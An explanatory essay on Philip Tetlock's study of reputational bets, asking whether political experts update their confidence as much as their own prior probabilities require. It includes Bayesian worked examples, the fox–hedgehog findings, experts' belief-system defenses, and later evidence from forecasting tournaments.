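# Tetlock's reputational bets: do experts update as much as they promised?

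## What a reputational bet is and how Tetlock set the test

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, has studied since the 1980s how well experts forecast political and economic events. Most readers know his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* for its results on the accuracy of those forecasts. In chapter 4, he also asked whether experts whose forecasts fail lose as much confidence in the theories behind them as their own earlier probability judgments require.

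Tetlock called those earlier judgments a reputational bet. Before anyone knows the outcome, the expert estimates how likely it would be if their own theory were right and how likely it would be if a rival theory were right. These two numbers determine how much the result should change the expert's confidence in their theory. The expert stakes this confidence rather than money.

A researcher settles a reputational bet by comparing an expert's later beliefs with the same expert's earlier ones, but measures accuracy by comparing a forecast with what happened. An expert can do well on one measure and badly on the other. An economist who puts 90% on a recession that never arrives has made a bad forecast, but may still update perfectly by giving up as much confidence as their earlier probabilities imply. An analyst who treats one lucky hit as proof of a whole world view has forecast correctly but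 updated too much. The researcher can run the test without settling which theory is true, which is useful in politics, where rival camps often can't agree on that even after the event.

In an interview with Nathan Labenz, *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock traced the project to 1984, when he had just gained tenure at Berkeley and specialists were arguing about where the Soviet Union was heading. Liberals worried that Reagan was driving Moscow into a neo-Stalinist retrenchment, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would not change. Then Gorbachev took power and introduced more radical reforms than either camp had expected, yet both felt vindicated. Conservatives said American pressure had forced the change, and liberals said the crumbling economy would have forced it regardless. Because neither camp had put numbers on record beforehand, nobody could show either one that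 it had lost the argument.

### The project

Tetlock began by studying Sovietologists and later added other experts. Over about two decades he collected some 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts, though those totals cover the whole project, not just the reputational bets. A 2011 lead essay in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, describes the experts as anonymous economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, each making subjective judgments in isolation. According to *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field.

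A standard question offered three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. For example, the outcomes might be that a government would lose ground, hold its position or strengthen it at the next election, or that GDP growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Most questions were about events one, three or five years ahead, and the outcomes of most were known by 2003.

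Collins reports that the experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than those of a "chimp" who gives every outcome the same probability. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts did. They say that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields or a simple extrapolation from base rates, but that the project never showed that a dart-throwing chimp would have done as well.

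### Foxes and hedgehogs

Style of thinking separated the better forecasters from the worse ones, while years of experience and working inside one's own specialty did not. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehog" and "fox". He borrowed the labels from a 1953 essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who took them from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus about the fox that knows many things and the hedgehog that knows one big thing. In Tetlock's use, a hedgehog is an expert who explains events through one big theory and extends it confidently to new cases. A fox draws on many partial explanations, is self-critical and distrusts grand theories. The labels describe how experts hold their views, and there were hedgehogs on both the left and the right.

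Tetlock placed people between the two poles with a questionnaire about how they think. An early version, which he described in a 1998 article, had eight statements adapted from a longer psychological scale for "need for closure" (roughly, a taste for settled answers). Experts rated their agreement with each statement on a nine-point scale. Someone with a high need for closure would agree that clear rules and order at work are essential for success, and that they dislike questions with many possible answers. Other statements described the opposite tendency, such as usually being able to see how both sides in a conflict could be right.

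People may flatter themselves on a form like that, so in the same article Tetlock added a measure that didn't rely on self-description. He asked the experts whether the 20th century had to be as violent as it was, and had coders grade the answers on a seven-point scale. Answers that named only forces pushing in one direction scored 1, while those that tried to integrate two opposing forces scored 5. The two coders, who knew neither the hypotheses nor whose answers they were reading, agreed closely (0.85). Experts with a high need for closure tended to give simpler answers, and Tetlock merged the two measures into one.

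The result is a continuum. "Hedgehog" and "fox" name its ends, and plenty of experts sit in the middle.

### What the experts had to say, and when

Tetlock was already following experts through confirmed and failed predictions in a 1999 article, which he republished in shorter form as *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002). The experts gave conditional forecasts, meaning the probability of one event assuming something else holds, and he tracked their reactions in real time. In 1988 he asked Soviet specialists to forecast the next five years of the Communist Party, and some expected it to grow more authoritarian. In 1988 and 1989 he asked observers of South Africa for forecasts, and some expected white minority rule to continue or become harsher.

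A reputational bet takes two interviews. In the first, before the outcome, the expert answers three questions:

1. How likely is it that your own understanding of the forces at work is correct? (This is the prior.)
2. If it is correct, how likely is each of the possible outcomes?
3. If the most influential rival view is correct instead, how likely is each of those same outcomes?

In the second interview, after the deadline has passed, the interviewer again asks how confident the expert is in their theory. The answer is the expert's actual posterior.

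Tetlock calculated each expert's promised posterior by putting the expert's three answers into Bayes' theorem. No expert actually said, "if the party liberalizes, I will drop from 80% to 36%." So when Tetlock wrote that experts failed to honor their bets, he meant an implied promise, and some of them may never have noticed what their answers committed them to. That makes the failure a little more forgivable, although the numbers he used were their own.

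Writing down the experts' forecasts beforehand also means that a bet can be settled without relying on memory, which is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to remember a forecast as closer to the outcome than it was. Collins notes that many of the experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had.

### The arithmetic

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use here in its odds form:

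posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of the expert's own theory divided by the probability of the rival theory. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed outcome if the expert's theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival theory is true.

Suppose an analyst in 1988 thinks the Soviet Communist Party will become more authoritarian within five years. The analyst is 80% confident in the theory behind this forecast and 20% confident in a rival theory, assuming for simplicity that these are the only two. The prior odds are therefore 0.8 to 0.2, or 4:1. The analyst gives the forecast outcome a probability of 0.9 if their own theory is right and 0.3 if the rival is right.

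If the crackdown never comes, the likelihood ratio is 1/7, because that outcome had probability 0.1 under the analyst's theory and 0.7 under the rival. Multiplying the prior odds of 4:1 by 1/7 gives 4:7, so the probability of the analyst's theory falls to 4/11, or about 0.36. The analyst should now consider the rival theory more likely.

If it does come, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, the odds rise to 12:1, and the posterior is 12/13, or about 0.92.

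The prescribed update is therefore a fall of 0.44 after a failure and a rise of only 0.12 after a success. This difference follows from the analyst's own estimates, though it can look unfair. Overall, they think the crackdown has a 0.78 chance of happening (0.8 × 0.9 plus 0.2 × 0.3). They therefore have a 78% chance of rising to 0.92 and a 22% chance of falling to 0.36, which averages out at their starting confidence of 0.80. Bold forecasters always have a large chance of gaining a little confidence and a small chance of losing a lot.

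With three possible outcomes, it also matters how the forecast fails. Suppose the analyst splits the remaining 0.1 under their own theory into 0.08 for "no change" and 0.02 for "the party loosens its grip", and thinks the rival theory gives those outcomes 0.3 and 0.4. The posterior probability of the analyst's theory is then about 0.52 if nothing changes and about 0.17 if the party loosens its grip. Both outcomes refute the forecast, but the formula lowers confidence in the theory much more after the second, as a sensible analyst would.

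These prescribed posteriors are quite sensitive to the inputs. If the analyst had given the crackdown a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9 under their own theory, the posterior after a failed prediction would be 0.53 instead of 0.36. People's hunches aren't that precise. Collins suspects that experts made many of the project's judgments off the top of their heads, with nothing serious at stake. In their later paper, Tetlock and colleagues raise a deeper worry that respondents asked for a probability may answer an easier question, about how strongly some regime or leader tends toward a certain kind of behavior, and then somehow turn that impression into a number. An expert who says 0.9 but means "the pressures all run that way" hasn't quite made the bet that the formula assumes.

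So a single expert missing the prescribed figure by a few points shows very little. But Tetlock found that experts who were wrong regularly fell short of the benchmark, and that hedgehogs fell short by much more than foxes. Carelessness of this sort doesn't obviously explain either pattern, because it should push the benchmark too high for some people and too low for others.

### The number experts leave out

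Few experts spontaneously considered one of the three questions in the first interview, which was how likely an outcome would be if a rival theory were right and they were wrong about how the world works. Collins writes that when Tetlock broke their predictions down, the odds they gave almost always assumed that their own interpretation was correct. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, writes more bluntly that experts generally set their probabilities as though they were 100% right and those who disagreed were wrong. This was true of both foxes and hedgehogs.

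In the example, the invented analyst should tell a journalist that the chance of a crackdown is 78%, because there is a one-in-five chance that the rival theory is right, which would make a crackdown much less likely. An analyst with the habit Tetlock found would say 90%, presenting a conditional forecast as an unconditional one, probably without noticing.

The habit inflates the forecast, and then it makes learning from the result impossible, because without the rival's number there is no likelihood ratio. Keep the prior at 0.8 and the analyst's own 0.9, and change only the probability of a crackdown under the rival theory:

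| Probability of the event under the rival theory | Posterior if the event fails to occur | Posterior if it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The same failed forecast, made with the same confidence, can call for an analyst to lose most of their confidence in a theory or none of it, depending on how likely the rival theory made the outcome. If both theories gave the event a probability of 0.9, its failure to occur was equally unlikely under each, so the analyst has no reason to update. In the last row, the analyst should become *more* confident after being wrong, because the outcome was even less likely under the rival theory. Experts who know only that their own theory made an outcome unlikely can't say what it means for the theory until they work out how likely it was under the rival.

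LeCompte's version of the finding has a worse implication. Someone who gave their own theory a probability of 1 would have prior odds of 1:0, and multiplying those odds by any likelihood ratio above zero leaves them unchanged. Hardly any expert would claim to be that certain when asked directly, but one who reasons that way in forecast after forecast will behave much like someone who would.

Tetlock's procedure gets around this by asking the expert for the missing number, but the expert may have a poor idea of what the rival theory implies. If the analyst says 0.3 where an adherent of the rival view would have said 0.6, the prescribed posterior after a failure is 0.36 instead of 0.50. This doesn't undermine a test of whether people live up to their own numbers, because the mistaken estimate is also their own. It matters much more to anyone who wants the outcome to decide between the theories,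 and Tetlock and colleagues now propose that the opposing schools negotiate the terms of such bets with each other before the events.

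## How far foxes and hedgehogs changed their minds

Tetlock measured each expert's change of mind as a share of the prescribed update. If an expert's own numbers implied a loss of 40 points of confidence and the expert gave up 10, the share is 25%. Collins and LeCompte both report that after failed forecasts, foxes moved 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs 19%. After successful forecasts, hedgehogs moved more of the prescribed amount than foxes did, 80% compared with 60% according to LeCompte.

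Despite the 19% figure, hedgehogs in some of the exercises moved the wrong way and became more confident in the theory that had just failed. Neither Collins nor LeCompte says how many experts each percentage covers or how widely they varied, so small differences shouldn't be given much weight. The 40-point gap after failed forecasts is large enough to take more seriously, and Tetlock found a similar pattern when experts faced new data instead. LeCompte reports that foxes made small concessions to data that contradicted them, while hedgehogs hardened their positions.

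Hedgehogs could make a smaller share of the prescribed update than foxes and still change their minds more, though, because they typically made bolder predictions and so committed themselves to bigger changes. Suppose a hedgehog and a fox are each 80% confident in their own theory, and both think a rival theory gives some event a 30% chance. The hedgehog says the event has a 98% chance under their own theory, and the fox says 70%. If the event doesn't happen, the hedgehog's confidence should fall to 10% and the fox's only to 63%. If the hedgehog makes 19% of the prescribed change and the fox 59%, the hedgehog moves 13 points and the fox 10. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from hedgehogs overstating their odds in the first interview, as well as from stubbornness in the second.

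### What the percentages do to one analyst

The analyst in the earlier example was 80% confident in a theory that predicted a Soviet crackdown. The table shows how confident they would be after making only the reported share of the promised update. These numbers are an illustration, not Tetlock's data, because they apply group figures to one made-up person.

| The analyst updates like | After a failure | After a success | Average if the crackdown has a 0.78 chance | Average if the rival theory is right (0.30 chance) |
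|---|---|---|---|---|
| a perfect Bayesian | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| a fox | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| a hedgehog | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

After a prediction fails, even foxes still think their own theory is slightly more likely to be right than the rival theory, although the probabilities they gave beforehand imply that the rival is more likely.

The averages matter more than the single outcomes. If the chance of a crackdown is 0.78, as the analyst's own numbers imply, a Bayesian's average posterior equals the prior of 0.80, because anyone who expects the evidence to raise their confidence on average should have raised it already. The fox updates too little by about the same proportion in both directions, so the fox's average is also about 0.80. The hedgehog averages 0.78 × 0.90 + 0.22 × 0.72, or about 0.86.

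So the hedgehog can expect to gain six points of confidence before anything has happened. If the rival theory is right, however, the crackdown has only a 0.3 chance and the hedgehog's confidence falls on average, but only to 0.77, while a Bayesian's would fall to 0.53. From this starting point, the hedgehog's confidence stays the same on average when the crackdown has a chance of about 46%. A hedgehog whose 78% forecasts come true only half the time will therefore still tend to grow more confident. Such a record is plausible, since LeCompte reports that hedgehogs were more often wrong than right when they were boldest.

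Suppose the analyst makes a second forecast on the same terms, and one of the two fails. A Bayesian ends at 0.63 whichever came first. The hedgehog ends at 0.85 if the failure came first and 0.83 if it came second, so one hit and one miss leave the hedgehog more confident than at the start. The fox ends at 0.69 or 0.65. An onlooker could see the hedgehog's difference from a Bayesian after the failures. Steadily rising confidence wouldn't reveal it, because even a perfect Bayesian with a bold theory would gain a little confidence most of the time.

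This may be related to an odd result in *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post about the book on the blog Overcoming Bias. Foxes forecast better inside their own fields than outside them, while hedgehogs forecast worse. If hedgehogs draw confidence even from a mixed record, they should be most overconfident where they have been making predictions longest, but the percentages don't prove that this is the cause.

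### Misremembering the bet

Hindsight bias couldn't change Tetlock's benchmark for how much experts should update, but it could change how much they thought they should. LeCompte reports that the experts remembered their own past forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and other people's as less accurate. Hedgehogs showed more of this bias than foxes.

Errors like these could account for a lot of under-updating. Suppose there was no crackdown, and the analyst remembers giving it a probability of 0.6 under their own theory, when they actually gave it 0.9. Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior of 0.70, close to the hedgehog's final figure in the table. If the analyst also remembers the probability under the rival theory as 0.5 instead of 0.3, the posterior is 0.76. Their confidence has then fallen by four points instead of 44, even though they did the arithmetic correctly and sincerely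 believe they kept their word.

Tetlock remarked, in Collins's paraphrase, that it is hard to tell someone they got it wrong if they think they got it right. One hedgehog suggested that hindsight bias might be useful because it unclutters the mind. Perhaps it does, but an expert who no longer remembers the original forecast can't learn much from its failure.

Tetlock weakened the bias by having experts work through scenarios based on the actual conditions at the time. Both groups' recollections then moved part of the way back toward what they had originally said.

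### Are foxes better Bayesians?

The title of Tetlock's chapter calls foxes better Bayesians than hedgehogs. This was clearly true after failed predictions, although foxes still made only about 60% of the prescribed update. Foxes also made about 60% of the prescribed update after successful predictions, but hedgehogs came closer to the full update in those cases.

In the analyst's case, the hedgehog ends up only slightly closer to the benchmark than the fox after a success, falling 0.02 short rather than 0.05. After a failure, the hedgehog falls 0.35 short and the fox 0.18. Hedgehogs came closest to the benchmark when the change it called for was small and flattering to them. An expert may sometimes have good reason to move less than the full amount, but luck can produce a success as easily as a failure. General caution about luck would therefore explain the foxes' updating (59% of the full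 amount after a failure and 60% after a success) much better than the hedgehogs' (19% and 80%).

Another exercise reflects worse on foxes. Around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the basic question added up to 1, as they should. He then split the possible futures into more detailed scenarios, which combined separatist election results, the referendum result, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, and asked for the probability of each. Collins reports that these probabilities added up to an average of 1.58 across the experts and 2.09 among foxes.

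The probabilities of mutually exclusive futures can't add up to more than 1, so these foxes had broken a more basic rule than Bayes' theorem. They could also no longer make a reputational bet, which requires a coherent set of probabilities under each theory.

Foxes' willingness to take each possibility seriously seems to explain both results. LeCompte says that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, and that the effect was stronger for foxes than for hedgehogs and stronger for scenarios of change than for the status quo. More detail made the error worse. Taking each possibility seriously helps when there is one rival theory to consider, but foxes who judge a dozen vivid scenarios one at a time can assign too much probability to each.

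Rescaling the probabilities to total 1 didn't remove the distortion. Suppose a fox first gave a breakup of Canada a 20% chance, then assigned detailed scenarios probabilities that added up to 0.90 for a breakup and 1.19 for Canada staying together. Dividing both by the total of 2.09 puts a breakup at 43%, more than twice the original estimate, even though the fox has learned nothing about Canada. (These figures are invented, except for the total.) When Tetlock's experts saw their logical errors, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes shifted toward the probabilities they had produced during the exercise.

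According to Collins, this brought the foxes' accuracy down to the hedgehogs' level. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* also reports that the foxes' scores fell, while the hedgehogs' didn't change because they had dismissed most of the unwelcome scenarios as far-fetched. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited. The exercise tested how experts handle imagined futures, not how they react to real outcomes, so it doesn't overturn the result on failed forecasts. But "better Bayesians" is too broad a description of the foxes, since they could easily be drawn into giving probabilities that added up to more than 200%.

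### What later tournaments found

The largest later body of evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock worked with the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers could revise their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (*Small steps to accuracy*, 2020) studied how 515 of these volunteers revised their forecasts across 481 questions, which typically stayed open for about three months.

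The average forecaster gave an initial estimate and revised it once, by about 20 percentage points. "Superforecasters", the project's title for the top 2% each season, revised more often and in smaller steps, making about five forecasts per question and moving 11 points at a time. The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy, penalizes forecasts by the square of their error, so 0 is perfect and a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Forecasters who made small, frequent updates averaged 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones.

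The good forecasters moved in small steps largely because their first estimates were already good and needed less correction, so their success doesn't support hedgehogs' reluctance to update. Forecasters who often re-entered the same number did worse. Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Shrinking the revisions made the scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20–30% improved the scores by 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have gained from larger updates and 25% from smaller ones. The median forecaster needed to enlarge revisions by only 10%.

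People under-reacted slightly on that test, but on another test in the same paper, most forecasters' estimates moved too much. Atanasov and colleagues based this other test on a rule from the economists Augenblick and Rabin. If a Bayesian starts at probability *p*, the squares of all their later changes, up to the final answer, should add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*). Someone who starts at 25% should average 0.1875. Forecasters who took small steps exceeded the expected total by only 0.006, and those who took large steps exceeded it by 0.074.

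Both results can be true. A forecaster who starts with a poor estimate may revise it back and forth a good deal while improving it, and still stop too soon. But together the results make it hard to say simply that people update too little.

Neither test measures whether someone has honored a reputational bet. The volunteers in the tournament never estimated how likely an outcome was under a rival theory, and they gave probabilities for events, not their confidence in a world view. The 65% who needed larger updates therefore can't be compared with the foxes' 59%. The volunteers also received regular scores and had less to defend. Most were American, and as Atanasov and colleagues point out, a question about who will lead Zimbabwe stirs their political passions less than one about American politics. These conditions may help explain why they came close to updating by the right amount when experts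 with a theory to protect did not.

The tournament is a weaker guide to the kind of upheaval that surprised the Sovietologists. When a regime collapses, a sensible forecaster may need to make a large update all at once, but of the tournament questions with a clear status quo, 77% ended with it intact. Atanasov and colleagues also analyzed a separate group of questions, made up of those that ended in change and those where timing didn't matter. In that group, the link between small updates and accuracy was weaker and no longer statistically significant, though only 165 forecasters had answered enough of the questions to be included.

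Forecasters who scored higher on open-mindedness, the trait closest to Tetlock's foxes, updated more often, but their updates were no smaller. Those who scored higher on reasoning tests made smaller updates. The project also randomly assigned about half its forecasters to a course of about an hour on base rates, combining sources and revising estimates. Trained forecasters made updates 12% smaller on average, which accounted for an estimated 29% of the course's benefit to accuracy, with a wide margin of error (9% to 55%). The course did not include advice to make small updates, and the simulation suggests that such advice would have backfired.

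## The defenses experts used and when they are legitimate

Experts who had been wrong seldom just ignored the failure. They usually gave a reason why it should count for little or nothing against their theory, and Tetlock called these reasons belief-system defenses. LeCompte lists seven from the book, and each is easy to recognize from political argument:

1. The conditions of the forecast were not met. An economist predicts that a trillion-dollar stimulus will restore growth. Congress passes a smaller one, growth stays weak, and the economist says that nobody tried the policy.
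2. An outside shock intervened. An analyst who expected Egypt's regime to survive 2011 could blame the protest of a single Tunisian fruit seller, which Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, describe as the start of that year's Arab uprisings.
3. The outcome almost happened. Soviet specialists who had forecast a more authoritarian Communist Party said that the hardliners' coup of 1991 nearly succeeded.
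4. It is only late. A forecaster who gave Canada five years to break up says that the next referendum will do it.
5. Politics is unpredictable. After the Arab uprisings took US intelligence agencies by surprise, their director, James Clapper, told a House committee, "We are not clairvoyant."
6. It was the right mistake to make. The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarizing a talk by Tetlock, lists this among the things experts were saying about the Iraq War.
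7. An improbable outcome simply occurred. A forecaster who gave the favorite an 85% chance of winning an election says that the other 15% came up.

### The 1998 study

Tetlock measured the use of such defenses in the second of two studies in his 1998 article, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*. Once the outcomes of their forecasts were known, he asked specialists on the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada how much they agreed with various defenses and how confident they still were in their reading of the situation.

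Experts whose forecasts had failed agreed with the defenses more than experts whose forecasts had come true did. Most experts who had been wrong had not seriously revised their beliefs.

The near-miss defense was more convincing in some cases than in others. Quebec's voters rejected independence by 50.6% to 49.4% in 1995, so the vote count alone shows that the outcome was close. Calling the Soviet coup a near miss requires believing that its leaders could have held on to power if they had won the first few days. Some observers who had expected white minority rule in South Africa to last said it would have done so without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. That may be true, but no one can observe what would have happened without them.

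Experts with a high need for closure used the defenses most. Among experts who had been wrong, those who defended themselves strongly tended to keep their confidence, while the others tended to lower it. The study can't show whether the defenses protected experts' confidence or whether experts who would have kept it anyway gave reasons because an interviewer asked for them.

This study used the early measure of need for closure and simplicity, not the later hedgehog-fox scale, so its result isn't strictly about hedgehogs. The evidence on hedgehogs comes from the book, where LeCompte reports that they relied more heavily on defenses after serious mistakes.

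### When a defense is right

A forecast never follows from a theory alone. The psychologist Lakens explains that researchers always test a theory together with other assumptions, including that all other things are equal. When the prediction fails, one of those assumptions may be wrong. An expert also learns much more over five years than whether one event occurred, and the simple version of the reputational bet leaves out this other information.

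The analyst in the earlier example was 80% confident in a theory under which a Soviet crackdown had a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.3 under the rival theory. Suppose that under either theory there was a 5% chance of a financial collapse that would weaken the Party and cut the probability of a crackdown to 0.1. This is compatible with the original 0.9 and 0.3, which already average over the possibility of a collapse. The probability of a collapse without a crackdown was then 0.045 (0.05 × 0.9) under both theories, so if that happens, the analyst is justified in staying at 80%.

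The table shows this case along with several variations. All the figures are invented.

| What the analyst learns | Probability under own theory | Probability under rival theory | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crackdown, and nothing else | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| No crackdown, after a collapse equally likely under both theories | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.80 |
| No crackdown, and no collapse either | 0.055 | 0.655 | 0.25 |
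| No crackdown, after a collapse three times as likely under the rival theory | 0.045 | 0.135 | 0.57 |
| No crackdown, but a failed hardline coup | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| No crackdown, and no coup attempt | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

An outside shock can completely excuse a failed forecast, but only if the rival theory didn't make the shock more likely. If an expert's rival had warned for years that the Soviet economy was about to collapse, the expert can't dismiss the collapse as an outside shock. A near miss can also be real evidence. For example, a theory of growing authoritarianism makes a hardline coup attempt more likely, so even a failed attempt can count in the theory's favor.

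These allowances can lower confidence as well as preserve it. If a collapse would have excused the analyst, a failure without one should count more heavily against him or her, and confidence should fall to 0.25 instead of 0.36. An expert who claims the excuse when it helps, but accepts only the standard reduction when it doesn't, will on average stay more confident than a Bayesian would.

An analyst who pleads "only late" concedes more, because the plea implies that the theory never made a crackdown within five years very likely. Suppose the analyst now puts the chance of no crackdown by the deadline at 0.5 under their own theory instead of 0.1. The prior odds of 4:1 are then multiplied by 0.5/0.7, and the posterior is 0.74 instead of 0.36. The theory survives, but the original 90% was badly overconfident, so the analyst has to admit to a mistake about either the theory or the forecast. The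 plea also weakens with repeated use. If two more five-year periods pass on the same terms without a crackdown, confidence in the theory should drop to 0.67 and then 0.59.

The same arithmetic shows roughly how much the experts would have to revise their original probabilities to justify their actual updates. If the analyst makes only the hedgehogs' average share of the prescribed update, they have in effect raised the probability of failure under their own theory from 0.10 to about 0.44 after the fact. For the foxes' share, the revised probability is about 0.21. An expert might honestly revise an offhand estimate by a few points, but changing it to 0.44 amounts to making a different forecast.

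Bad luck is often a true explanation, but the bet already allows for it. Under the analyst's theory, "no crackdown" had a probability of 0.1. If that probability had been zero, the posterior would be zero too, instead of 0.36. An analyst who cites bad luck as a reason to update less is therefore counting it twice.

The "right mistake" defense can justify a decision but not a belief. A government might sensibly prepare for a crackdown it considers unlikely if being caught unprepared would be a disaster. But that doesn't justify an expert in saying 90% while believing 40%, or in continuing to trust their theory after it fails.

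If events were unpredictable, experts had good reason to give less extreme probabilities in the first place, and they can't take credit for their successes either. Collins finds it somewhat comic that forecasters who began by thinking they were good at the job sounded like radical skeptics about forecasting by the end.

Tetlock warned in 1998 against concluding that the experts were irrational just because they used these defenses. Any of the defenses could be a valid objection in a particular case, and some of the experts who used them were probably right. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* also separates the question of whether the defenses are rational from how often experts use them and how well the defenses protect experts' confidence.

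### Selective use

The pattern across cases is better evidence of bias. Experts used the defenses mainly after failures, though most of the defenses apply just as well to successes. If the 1991 coup almost proved right the specialists who had forecast a harsher regime, then those who had forecast a milder one were almost wrong and should have given up some of the confidence they had gained.

Experts commonly said that their own failed forecast was a near miss and shouldn't count against them, but Collins reports that almost no one said this on behalf of people who had made a different failed forecast. This difference is hard to explain innocently. Experts may well know more about why their own forecasts failed, but whether a forecast nearly came true doesn't depend on who made it.

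The first study in Tetlock's 1998 article found the reverse habit in how experts think about history. Some of them held that when one state threatens to become too powerful, others unite against it, so Hitler was bound to lose. Tetlock asked experts about ways the war might have gone differently, such as Germany winning the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept bombing British airbases and radar stations. Experts committed to the theory resisted such suggestions more than other experts did. They seldom denied that Göring could have kept up the bombing. Most often they replied that even if he had, other forces would soon have led to the same outcome.

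Experts dismissed close calls that threatened their theories as implausible or as making no difference in the end, but treated those that rescued their forecasts as important. The article's subtitle summarizes both habits as "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right." Experts with a high need for closure did more of both.

LeCompte reports a similar pattern from the book. Hedgehogs were more likely than foxes to see the distant past as determined but the recent past, when they had been making forecasts, as highly contingent. History is unlikely to have become contingent around the time Tetlock began asking for predictions, although someone could sincerely believe that one particular period was determined and another contingent.

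Experts who had been more confident at the start also used more defenses. This is weaker evidence that the defenses were unjustified, because someone with good grounds for trusting a theory should suspect the surrounding assumptions first, just as a chemistry student who gets an impossible result suspects the equipment. But Bayes' theorem already takes the expert's high prior into account, so that prior can't also justify updating less than the theorem requires.

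### Giving hedgehogs credit for near misses

In chapter 6 of the book, Tetlock rescored the hedgehogs' forecasts in response to their complaints. These adjustments concern accuracy, not how much experts updated, but they help show whether accepting the excuses would have made much difference.

Giving credit for near misses was bound to help bold forecasters more than cautious ones. As a simplified example (not Tetlock's formula), suppose a scorer squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that didn't happen as 0. The penalty is 0.81 for a failed 90% forecast and 0.36 for a failed 60% forecast. If the scorer counts a near miss as 0.3 of an event, the penalties fall to 0.36 and 0.09, a reduction of 0.45 for the bold forecaster and 0.27 for the cautious one. Hedgehogs also had more misses to claim credit for.

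The credit did narrow the gap between hedgehogs and foxes, but according to LeCompte, only implausibly large amounts closed it. Other adjustments did less for the hedgehogs:

- Extra credit for extreme forecasts that came true did not make up for all the extreme forecasts that failed, under any reasonable scheme.
- Allowing for the difficulty of the questions helped both groups, so the hedgehogs did not catch up.
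- Hedgehogs and foxes disputed about equally often whether events had really refuted a forecast, so accepting their objections did not change the comparison.
- Collins reports that none of Tetlock's attempts to allow for "right mistakes" closed the gap.

Some hedgehogs objected that the questions covered too short a period and that long-run trends would prove them right. This applies the "only late" defense to a whole world view. Collins points out that the hedgehogs had many different ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about any such trend. The objection might therefore be valid for an individual hedgehog, but not for hedgehogs as a group.

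### The case for hedgehogs

The economist John Cochrane offers a more ambitious defense in Cato Unbound's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011). He accepts that nobody is very good at predicting what an economy will do next, but argues that economists mostly work on conditional forecasts, such as how much more GDP a stimulus would produce or how much less people would work if their taxes rose. Someone can be good at one kind of forecast without being good at the other. The slope of the yield curve (the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates) predicts recessions well, but a government that changes the slope won't necessarily affect the recession.

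Cochrane thinks one good tool and a few firm principles work better for conditional questions than a mixture of perspectives. His main example is Milton Friedman, who said in 1968 that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down and would lead to stagflation. Friedman reasoned from simple economic logic, ignored the big computer models, and was right. Cochrane adds that good hedgehogs know what they don't know, and that Friedman never published a quarterly inflation forecast.

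The first defense on the list is also easiest to use with conditional forecasts. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock point out that a government rarely enacts exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind. If it enacts something close and the predicted result doesn't follow, the forecaster can say that the conditions weren't met, as experts in chapter 4 did. Friedman's success is one example, chosen because it succeeded, and nobody has kept a comparable list of the hedgehogs whose simple logic failed.

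Gardner and Tetlock also doubt Cochrane's hypothesis on two empirical grounds. Experts are no better at predicting changes of policy or regime than at predicting the consequences, and they become less accurate as they judge more complicated combinations of events. Neither point quite addresses his claim. An economist might be bad at predicting whether Congress will raise a tax but still be good at predicting what happens if it does. Gardner and Tetlock agree that the hypothesis should be tested. The economist Robin Hanson, who also took part in the exchange, suggested collecting many conditional forecasts and scoring only those whose conditions come true. A researcher would need many more forecasts to get a clear answer this way.

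Gardner and Tetlock find another defense more plausible, which is that when something really surprising happens, a hedgehog has usually predicted it. This is because hedgehogs make so many extreme forecasts, which also produce a lot of false alarms. Whether the occasional hit justifies the false alarms depends on what is at stake, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

Hedgehogs may also be more useful in a group than alone. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the extreme errors canceled out. The foxes' averaged forecast beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the hedgehogs' beat 95% of individual hedgehogs.

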